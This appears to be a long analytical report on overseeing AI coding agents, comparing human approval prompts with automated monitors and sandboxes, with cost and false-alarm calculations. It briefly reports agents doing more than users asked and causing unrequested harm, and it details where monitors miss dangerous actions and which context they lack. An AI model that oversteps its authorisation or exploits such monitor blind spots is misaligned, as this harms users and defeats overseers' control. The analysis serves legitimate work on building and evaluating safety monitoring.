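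The rest of the decline in human oversight takes longer. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues see early signs of this among experienced developers who oversee programming agents. Some trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests. An engineer who no longer writes the live software may eventually lose the ability to judge whether a change to it is safe.

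In an engineering post about its automatic replacement for human approval, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accept 93 percent of approval prompts. In August 2026 it put the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic sells the replacement, so it has an interest in the result. The high rate is suspicious because the same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, which shows that they do push back when a question seems worth their attention. The rate alone does not prove carelessness, since a perfectly careful user would also accept 97 percent of commands if only three in a hundred were bad.

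An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so an engineer responsible for a live service might do better. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful.

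A tired approver who misses this much harm can limit the agent's speed without making it worth deploying. In the earlier example, one task in 1,000 caused a loss of $100,000, an average of $100 a task. An approver who stopped 13.6 percent of that harm would save $13.60 a task, enough to pay for about eight minutes of an engineer who costs $100 an hour. The company would still lose $36.40 on each $50 task, even before paying the engineer.

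Many users have stopped answering the prompts at all. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands (direct instructions to the computer) run without asking. Five percent allowed every such command, and another 43 percent had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

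Users also seem to require approval less often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. After about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from about 5 to 9 percent. Experienced users may be watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong instead of approving each action, which would be a sensible use of their attention.

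Interviews and incident reports point to less deliberate reasons. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to decide, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

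If repeated approval prompts make reviewers less attentive, an extra prompt about a harmless action can make them more likely to approve the next dangerous one. A company that requires approval for every action may then be below the safety-usefulness frontier, and could become both faster and safer by requiring fewer approvals. In that case, bad design causes part of the trade-off between safety and speed.

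### People at chosen points

Several proposals keep the person but reduce the number of decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two already in use, which are approving a whole plan instead of each step and letting actions inside a sandbox run without approval. By Anthropic's own account, sandboxing cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent. If prompts made up all of the 10 percent human share in the earlier example, and each took the same time, that cut would reduce the share to 1.6 percent. With an agent 20 times faster than a person, the speed-up would rise from 6.9 to 15.3 times. The gain would be smaller for the company whose live software lies outside the sandbox.

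The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people think more about approving a plan than a single command. But approving a plan also requires more trust in what the agent does next. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had agents that did more than they were asked to without exceeding their permissions. An engineer who approves a plan to repair a payment page has not agreed to a redesign of the checkout, even if both involve the same files.

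A prompt can also offer a better choice than yes or no. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that lets users attach a limit to a standing permission, such as allowing email only to addresses within their own company. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts, where "Always Allow" gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. Limited permissions also remove later prompts, but they still restrict what the agent can do unsupervised. The study had only 16 participants. It shows that people will use such options, but is weaker evidence of how much harm the limits would prevent.

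A company can also give an agent more freedom in stages. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) propose a rule they call justified delegation, under which a company gives an agent a wider range of actions only where evidence shows that the company can detect failures, recover from them and keep people in control. They distinguish agents that only recommend, agents that take reversible actions with approval, and agents that change things directly. The company might first let its agent propose changes, then make them on a test copy, and finally release small ones to customers once the company has shown that it can undo them quickly. The agent would still need approval for changes the company cannot undo, such as deleting customer records. Zhu and Cai acknowledge that the rule is a guideline that nobody has tested as a whole.

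Bainbridge's irony is a problem for all of these proposals. Making fewer decisions reduces fatigue, but it also leaves people further from the work and less prepared for the decisions that remain. Mitchell and colleagues recommend countering this with deliberate pauses, interfaces that help people regain their understanding of the situation, staff rotation, and practice that preserves skills. All of this takes human time, so a company that follows the advice loses some of the speed it gained by asking less often. Unlike with constant prompts, though, the time goes into decisions that people can make well.

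### Whether the law requires a person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, the people in charge must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret a system's output, and intervene, override the system or disregard its output. They must also stay alert to automation bias. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some types of system and August 2, 2028 for others.

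Many agents will fall outside these duties even then. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. An agent that helps decide who gets a university place would probably be high-risk. An agent that maintains an online shop's software probably would not, and Article 14 would then not prevent the shop from replacing its human approver with a monitor.

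The abilities on the list belong to people, so for a high-risk agent, monitoring software that nobody could overrule would not seem to satisfy the article. But being able to intervene does not require approving every action in advance. On that reading, a company could let a monitor check each action and block the dangerous ones, provided that a trained person could follow what was happening and stop the agent. This would remove most of the delay that approval causes.

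Such an arrangement could still fail in practice. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can realistically do it for each decision. A university official may have the formal power to stop a system that processes a thousand applications a minute, but may not learn of a mistake until the decisions have gone out.

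## How monitoring at the speed of an agent works, and what it costs

A monitor that approves actions in place of the engineer has to assess each one while the agent waits. Suppose an engineer asks the company's agent to speed up a slow web page, and the agent prepares a command to delete some database tables that appear to be unused. The monitor has a few seconds to determine whether the command fits the request and how much it could break.

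### One action from request to decision

The system first records the command, the request that led to it and the environment in which it would run. The later stages need to know the environment to judge the command, because deleting tables is routine on a test copy but disastrous on the live database. Tallam also wants the record to show who delegated the work to whom, since one agent often hands part of a task to another. Earlier actions matter too. For example, an agent that has just read confidential files may need a stricter limit on outgoing messages.

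Fixed rules then settle the easy cases. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, lets an agent read and search files without further checks. Such rules take almost no time to apply. Tallam's policy engine decides in under ten microseconds. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a version of Watcher that can block actions before they run. Its rules settle 55 percent of the actions in Apollo's own traffic, by either approving or refusing them.

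No rule allows the deletion from the live database, so the command goes to a filter that costs little to run. In auto mode, the filter is a language model that gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the same model reads the same material again and reasons before answering. The second reading can reuse most of the computation from the first, so the company pays mainly for the reasoning.

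Developers disagree about what the monitor should read. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations and the results of earlier commands. The explanations could persuade the monitor to accept a bad action, and the results may contain instructions that an attacker has planted. But the monitor then can't tell whether the agent looked up the names of the tables or guessed them. Apollo Research found that removing the agent's messages made its monitor worse, while removing the results did little harm and saved a lot of money. The two companies used different test data, so both findings may be correct.

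Tallam lists six things the system can do besides allow or block an action: pause the agent, ask a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action, postpone it until some condition is met, or undo it afterwards. The company might postpone the deletion until somebody has made a backup. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the session ends if nobody is there. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one more attempt by the agent instead of taking an engineer's time, which keeps down h, the cost of a false stop in the earlier formula.

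A monitor can also try the command out first. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a system that runs a command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. In one case, a database update the user requested would also have deleted three tables. Auto mode had allowed it, but the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approving model blocked it. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents a task. The method works only for actions a sandbox can imitate, so it would be hard to use for a payment or an email to a customer.

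### Checks before action and reviews after action

Apollo Research decides which failures to block in real time by asking how quickly the harm occurs and whether it can be repaired. If an agent writes code with a security flaw, another monitor can find the flaw when the agent submits its change. If the agent overstates a research result, a delay of a few minutes does no damage and leaves time to use a more capable model. But a company has to stop an agent before it puts private data on the public internet, because the company may never get the data back.

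| | Check before action | Review after action |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the agent | Up to several seconds for each action a model examines | None |
| Cost | Every risky action needs a check, on a model fast enough to keep up | The company can review a sample, or pay for slower and better models |
| Available evidence | The proposed action and what led to it | The results as well |
| What it can prevent | The action itself | Later actions, and damage that can still be undone |

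OpenAI's monitoring system reviews the work of the company's internal programming agents after they finish. According to IT Brief Australia, the system reads each interaction within 30 minutes of it ending, rates its severity and alerts staff. In its first five months it covered tens of millions of agent runs, and no real interaction received the highest severity rating, though this count excludes any cases the monitor missed. OpenAI wants to shorten the delay, which could eventually let the system check actions before they run.

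The earlier formula for net value can be extended to reviews. Let ρ be the share of a loss that the company can still avert when the alarm arrives. The expected harm per task is then

$$p(1-\rho d)L$$

For a check that runs before the agent acts, ρ is 1. Suppose such a check detects 90 percent of harmful tasks and a slower review detects 99 percent. The review prevents more harm than the check only if its ρ is above 0.91. ρ might be that high for deleted tables with a fresh backup, but it will be close to zero for leaked customer records.

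Checking an agent's actions before they run adds a delay that is short by human standards. An agent that sent 90 commands to an approver taking 3.2 seconds each would wait just under five minutes in total. The delay grows with the number of actions, so a company that wants to limit it has a reason to check in advance only the actions that would be hard to undo, and review the rest afterwards.

### Why two stages are cheap

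Let c₁ be the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the expensive one, and s the share of actions that the first passes on to the second. The average cost per action is

$$C = c_1 + s\,c_2$$

Suppose the cheap check costs c₁ = 0.1 cents per action, the expensive one costs c₂ = 2 cents, and the cheap check sends a fraction s = 5 percent of actions to the expensive one. The average cost is then c₁ + sc₂ = 0.2 cents per action, a tenth of the cost of using the expensive check every time. Using two stages is cheaper than using the expensive check alone whenever c₁ is less than (1 − s)c₂. The average delay follows the same formula, with each check's delay in place of its cost, but an action that needs both checks has to wait for both.

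*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images. In that method, a first layer that needed little computation quickly rejected most negative examples and left the ambiguous ones for processing that needed more.

Two stages also change which errors the monitor makes. It blocks an action only if both stages object. If the first stage detects a share d₁ of harmful actions, and the second detects a share d₂ of those it receives, the whole system detects

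$$d = d_1 d_2$$

The same multiplication applies to false alarms. The first stage should therefore flag too many actions rather than too few, because the second stage can correct a false alarm but never receives an action that the first has let through.

Auto mode follows this pattern. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the second reduced that to 0.4 percent. But the share of real dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent, because the second stage wrongly cleared about one in nine of those the first had caught.

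In a small test in *Parallax* (2026), a system blocked 18 of 50 harmless actions when a classifier that uses little compute made the final decision on every type of action. Most of these errors arose because the classifier was trained on written text rather than on agents' actions. When the system sent the types of action that the classifier tended to misjudge straight to a second model, it blocked none of the 50. Even so, a system that wrongly blocks 5 percent of harmless actions would block none in a test of 50 about one time in 13.

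### How Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper

The best-documented fall in the cost of monitoring comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations rather than agents for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are good evidence of what it costs to check everything a model writes, but weaker evidence of how well a monitor would protect a live database.

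*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version of its classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model. The overhead was high because separate models read all the traffic. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute its monitoring needs. Anthropic first built a classifier that read each answer together with the question, which made the system harder to fool but used 50 percent more compute. It then put a smaller model in front, which used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on roughly 10 percent of the traffic. By the formula, the two stages together use 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger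 model on everything. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that total, the same share the paper reports.

To reduce the computation in the first stage, they replaced the smaller model with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces while writing its answer. In their example, a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe adds so little computation that c₁ is practically zero. It passed on 5.5 percent of the traffic, so the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the previous 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

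| Version | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The final version was cheaper to run and harder to defeat than the old one, so it improved the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Two-stage checking accounts for only part of the 5.4-fold saving between the second and third rows, because an updated classifier model alone accounts for a factor of three. The safety result rests on one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, so the exact failure rate is uncertain.

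The often-quoted overhead of about 1 percent comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4. The figure fits the table, since 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent is 0.8 percent. But the overhead is a share of what the guarded model costs to run, so the same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model.

The refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop from the original rate of 0.38 percent. However, the table lists the old system's rate as only 0.073 percent, which makes the drop about a third. The two-stage version without the probe refused even less than the final version, so the last step saved computing power but slightly increased refusals.

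### The automatic permission mode in Claude Code

Auto mode is a closer match for the company with the live software, because it judges actions. By November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it had also become the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan.

The 0.4 percent false alarm rate comes from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's own employees. The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, which Anthropic took from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, auto mode missed 5.7 percent. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by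 the user. Anthropic concedes that someone who carefully reviews every action may become less safe by switching to auto mode.

By August 2026 the published results were better. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 89 percent of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the company's paid testers had refused 13.6 percent of the same commands. The commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, so the test left out the doubtful cases that had caused most of the real misses. Apollo Research attacked auto mode in a separate test, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the system.

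Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with much less favourable results. Its 128 scenarios varied in how much a request could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (81 percent), and it blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions. One reason for the misses is that 36.8 percent of the actions fell outside the classifier's scope, as *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes.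 But even among the actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70 percent of the unauthorised ones.

The tests differ mainly in the actions they contain. A monitor can do well on obviously dangerous actions but badly on actions taken in response to vague requests, where even engineers might disagree about what the user allowed. A company that gives its agent precise instructions can expect results closer to Anthropic's than a company that tells its agent to "clean things up" can.

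Anthropic does not publish how much computing auto mode uses or how much delay it adds. It says only that the classifier uses "a small number of extra tokens" for each action. In August it stopped charging subscribers on most plans for these tokens. Anthropic now pays for them, so monitoring looks free to those subscribers when they decide whether to use it.

### Watcher Live

Apollo, which sells Watcher Live, reports that the monitor catches 93 percent of high-severity failures with under 1 percent false alarms, and that it adds 3 to 5 percent to the cost of running the agent and 6 to 8 percent to the agent's running time. The system applies fixed rules first, then a fast model passes about 6 percent of all actions to a slower model, which makes the final decision.

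Both models rate each action from 1 (ordinary work) to 10 (a catastrophe that could destroy the organisation). The detection rate covers severities 8 to 10 in a dataset of 1,965 actions, which Apollo made by inserting failures into records of real programming sessions. The false alarm rate covers only severities 1 to 3. Neither rate covers severities 4 to 7, which include reading a password file for no good reason and rewriting a shared version history. False alarms are most likely in this range, because whether such actions are acceptable depends on the company and the task.

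Apollo also chose its models and thresholds using these same evaluations, so the monitor would probably do somewhat worse on new data. It caught every failure of severity 9 or 10, but Apollo doesn't say how many there were. A tester would need to see a monitor catch about 600 harmful actions without a miss to be 95 percent confident that it detects at least 99.5 percent of such actions, which is roughly the rate required in the earlier example with a $10 million loss.

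Apollo measured the overheads on 7,500 actions from its own recent programming sessions. The figures exclude the work of setting up the monitor and handling the actions it passes to people. If the overheads are similar elsewhere, Watcher Live would add about two minutes to the agent's 27 minutes of programming in the earlier example, where human approval added an hour. The company in that example would save the hour only if it trusted the monitor enough to drop human approval.

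### What sandboxes and narrow permissions add

An agent with no connection to the live database cannot delete its tables, even if a monitor misjudges the agent's actions. Sandboxes and narrow permissions limit the damage from mistakes that nobody notices, and they don't need a model to read every step. Understanding AI, which recommends a separate sandbox for each copy of an agent, points out that such limits are harder to apply to human employees, who need access for many kinds of work.

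Somebody still has to decide which permissions each task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that decide this automatically. A small specialised model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks. Claude Haiku, a general-purpose model, did so in 11 percent, but it left more risk from unneeded permissions.

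The limits are worth their cost if they prevent enough damage. In the earlier example with a $100,000 loss, the monitored agent earned $37.60 a task. Suppose adding narrow permissions cuts the loss to $10,000, but a task earns nothing if the agent lacks a permission it needs. If 11 percent of tasks fail this way, the company earns $41.10 a task, more than with the monitor alone. If 21 percent fail, it earns $36.10, which is less than with the monitor alone. In practice, an engineer could grant the missing permission and run the task again, which would lower the cost of the limits.

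Permissions also can't express many of the rules companies care about. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written in ordinary language for Claude Code. An automatic classifier estimated that the program's built-in controls could enforce 16.6 percent of them, and a check by human readers suggested that the true share is lower. A permission can block access to a file or a website, but enforcing a rule such as "never commit secrets" requires judging what a file contains, which a monitor can do.

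*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) responds to the case for sandboxes by arguing that constraints depend on a company being able to predict failures, while monitoring exists for the failures it can't predict. This objection is strong against a list of forbidden actions but weaker against a sandbox that blocks everything except what the task needs, because such a sandbox also stops unforeseen failures that require any other access. It can't stop failures that use access the agent must have. The company's agent has to be able to change the live software, and no permission setting can allow good changes while blocking bad ones.

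### The missing records

All of this depends on good records, which many companies don't have. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that keeping and processing a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool use would become impractically expensive.

They give no figures for the bank, but *Shall We Approve?* indicates that the expense lies in having a model read the records. Its median raw record of what a command did was 62.5 kilobytes, compared with 0.9 kilobytes for the short report. A million raw records a day would come to 62.5 gigabytes, which is easy to store. At four characters to a token and an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, having a model read them would cost about $15,600 a day, and reading a million short reports would cost $225.

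Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies record less detail and monitor most heavily where mistakes matter most, so that an agent that checks loan applications is monitored more closely than one that summarises meetings. They also point to network security, where companies cut costs by logging, for example, one in every 1,000 packets of data. Sampling works for an attack that produces thousands of packets, but a one-in-1,000 sample would miss a single disastrous action 99.9 percent of the time.

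Even a bank that is willing to pay may not have all the information it needs for monitoring, because different companies hold different parts of it. The AI developer may have records of the model's calls, a software supplier may have records of how its tools were used, and a credit agency may have records of the data requests. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for recording which model an agent called, what tools it used and what data it read. Without one, a monitor built for one supplier's records may not work with another's.

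More complete records also create a new risk, because a full log of what the bank's agents do would contain its clients' identity documents and credit histories. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend logs that reveal any tampering and leave out or black out personal data where necessary. Srikumar and Nguyen want the shared format to specify from the start who may read the records and how long companies keep them.

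Missing information makes a monitor less accurate as well as harder to build. After Apollo's attacks, Anthropic strengthened auto mode mainly by giving the monitor more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public or private. Uploading the same file is routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public. If only the supplier knows whether the repository is public, the bank's monitor cannot reliably distinguish the two.

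## False alarms and the people who must review them

When harmful actions are rare, even a monitor with a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Apollo reports that Watcher Live flags 93 percent of harmful actions and at most 1 percent of harmless ones. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the monitor would catch about 9 of the 10 and flag about 10,000 harmless actions, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, one day's alarms would take about 830 hours to review, which is a full day's work for 104 people.

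### Why most alarms are false

Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones in this example by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more alarms than the harmful ones can. Let b be the base rate, meaning the share of all actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

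With b at 0.001 percent and d at 93 percent, the result depends almost entirely on f:

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 834 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8.5% | 9 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 48% | 1.6 hours |

At a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent, reviewing the false alarms would take about 8 hours a day and reviewing the true ones another 45 minutes, so one person could nearly keep up. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would catch less than one more harmful action a day and leave the number of false alarms unchanged.

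In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson did the same calculation for software that detects break-ins on a computer network. He imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them left by two attacks. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. From research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, he concluded that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. They may then ignore it even when they have time to check. Nobody had tested this on network security staff. If he was right, a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent is still too high for the company's agents, because 11 alarms in 12 would be false.

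A buyer will struggle to confirm a rate that low. To be 95 percent confident that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 0.01 percent, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless actions with no false alarms, many times more than Apollo Research's whole test set. Apollo says that Watcher Live blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions in everyday use. At that rate, a million actions would produce up to 1,000 blocks, which would take a person about 83 hours to review at five minutes each.

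Five minutes may also be too short. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that when a monitor flags a bank's agent for a possible compliance violation, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client. That takes knowledge of banking as well as practice with alarms. If each review takes 20 minutes, the 9 hours in the table become 36.

As agents improve, each alarm is less likely to be real. If they improve until only 1 action in a million is harmful, reviewers will have just as many false alarms to read, but only about 1 alarm in 10,800 will be real.

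### Alarm overload in security operations centres

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks, have worked under these conditions for decades. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses four years of alerts from the centre at a supercomputing facility in Illinois. The network monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a team of nine, and about 0.01 percent of them related to successful attacks. At five minutes each, 24,000 alerts would take 2,000 hours to review, so the team could not have read them all. From 2020 the centre used a router that handled some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the address responsible. The facility deliberately lets outside researchers connect to much of its network, so an ordinary company may see fewer alerts.

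At least 27 percent of these alerts recorded attacks that failed. Another 49 percent were "benign triggers", in which the monitor correctly detected the activity it was designed to detect, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners about the problem. The 99 percent in the title is one analyst's estimate, and the interviews suggest that most of those alarms were benign triggers. Another practitioner had a customer that sold drop tables, a kind of furniture. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also the command for deleting a table from a database. The same problem arises in monitoring an agent whenever only the circumstances show whether a command is acceptable.

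People who distrust alarms may also refuse to let software act on them. In 2013, attackers stole card data from the American retailer Target. Target's new detection software spotted the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, false alarms make most security operations centres wary of automated decisions that could disrupt the business.

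More recent surveys are consistent with this. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that 73 percent of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64 percent a year earlier. The share of organisations with fully automated responses fell from 16 to 13 percent, which Lemon thinks probably reflects caution about false alarms and disruption. A security software company sponsored the survey.

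Estimates of the overload vary widely. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), another sponsored paper, calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that the most common size of a fully staffed centre is 2 to 10 people. But *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at only about 100 alerts a day, and notes that no standard benchmark exists. Two companies that sell security products also disagree about how many alerts are neglected. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports Prophet Security's estimate that 28 percent go uninvestigated, while Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports Vectra AI's figure of 63 percent. Definitions probably explain part of the difference,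 since some centres count every signal from every tool and others count only the cases that reach a person.

Reviewers can still misjudge the alarms they look at. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from their own network. They judged 83 percent correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. If the company's reviewers were right that often about both true and false alarms, each day they would confirm 7 or 8 of the 9 true alarms and about 1,700 of the 10,000 false ones. The company would then need a second review of the confirmed alarms.

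Teams also reduce the number of alerts they must review by telling the monitor to ignore whatever keeps setting it off. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to a public collection of detection rules. Contributors added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87 percent of exceptions were still in force three years later. Most were probably sensible when added, but together they can lower the detection rate without anyone deciding to accept more risk. A company should therefore not assume that a monitor still detects 93 percent of harmful actions after a few years of such changes.

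### Where to set the threshold

Many monitors give each action a score, and the company chooses the score at which the monitor flags an action. Watcher Live's default threshold is 6 out of 10. A bank could lower it, while someone building a personal website might raise it. A lower threshold catches more harm but causes more false alarms, so choosing a threshold still involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

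Suppose, for illustration, that the company can choose between three settings of the same monitor. The lenient setting detects 80 percent of harmful actions with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the middle setting detects 93 percent with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and the strict setting detects 99 percent with a false alarm rate of 3 percent. If reviewers cost $100 an hour, moving from the lenient to the middle setting costs about $75,000 a day and catches 1.3 more harmful actions a day, or about $58,000 for each one. Moving from the middle to the strict setting costs about $278,000 for each additional harmful action caught. If a harmful action costs the company $100,000, it should choose the middle setting.

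The same reasoning applies to a single alarm. If a review costs r and prevents a loss L whenever the action is harmful, the alarm is worth reviewing when the chance of harm is greater than r/L. A five-minute review costs $8.33. If the loss would be $1,000, the company should review any action with more than a 1 in 120 chance of being harmful. If the loss would be $100,000, the threshold falls to 1 in 12,000.

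This rule requires reviewers to stay alert through thousands of false alarms, and the evidence on approval prompts suggests that they won't. If fatigued reviewers recognise only 13.6 percent of harmful actions, the share that Anthropic's paid testers refused, the middle setting prevents 1.3 harmful actions a day. The lenient setting sends them a tenth as many alarms. If that kept them alert enough to recognise half of the harmful actions, it would prevent 4 a day. Raising the threshold can therefore make the company safer as well as faster, until the additional harmful actions the monitor misses outnumber the additional ones that alert reviewers catch.

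The company could let the monitor block every flagged action and use people only to release the harmless ones. Tired reviewers would then do less damage, although some might release a harmful action out of habit. But false alarms would delay about 10,000 harmless actions a day, so the company would still be under pressure to raise the threshold.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for a time before responding to alarms, because acting on every alarm takes a lot of resources and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Similarly, a company might let an agent continue after one mild alarm and stop it after a second. This would work better for a pattern of small oversteps than for a single command that deletes a database.

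### Better monitors and shared blind spots

To escape this choice, a company has to improve the monitor itself, which it can do by adding more context. One centre in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues investigated a surge of strange traffic before learning that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling the team. Advance notice would have taken almost no effort and would have explained the alarm without making a real attack harder to detect.

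More precise rules prevent false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research that criticises alert-sorting machine learning tools as "end of pipe" solutions, because they filter the excess alerts afterwards instead of preventing them.

A second monitor can help a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose each monitor wrongly flags a share f of harmless actions, and the company acts only when both object. Let k be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the monitors always make the same ones. Both monitors wrongly flag a share

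$$f^2 + k f(1-f)$$

If f is 1 percent and the monitors' errors are unrelated, the million actions produce 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 between the errors raises the number to about 1,090. At 0.5 it is about 5,050, so the company would be paying for two monitors to remove about half of the false alarms.

Shared errors weaken protection in the same way. If the company acts when either monitor flags an action, two monitors that each miss 7 percent of harmful actions will together miss about 0.5 percent if their errors are unrelated, but 3.7 percent if the correlation is 0.5. In an extreme case, Yang and colleagues found that 4 of the 11 successful attacks they studied could not be detected from network alerts, so more people or software reading the same alerts would not have revealed them. Two copies of one AI model reading the same record are also likely to share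 many errors. A second monitor would be more useful if it used different evidence, such as the state of the database as well as the agent's commands.

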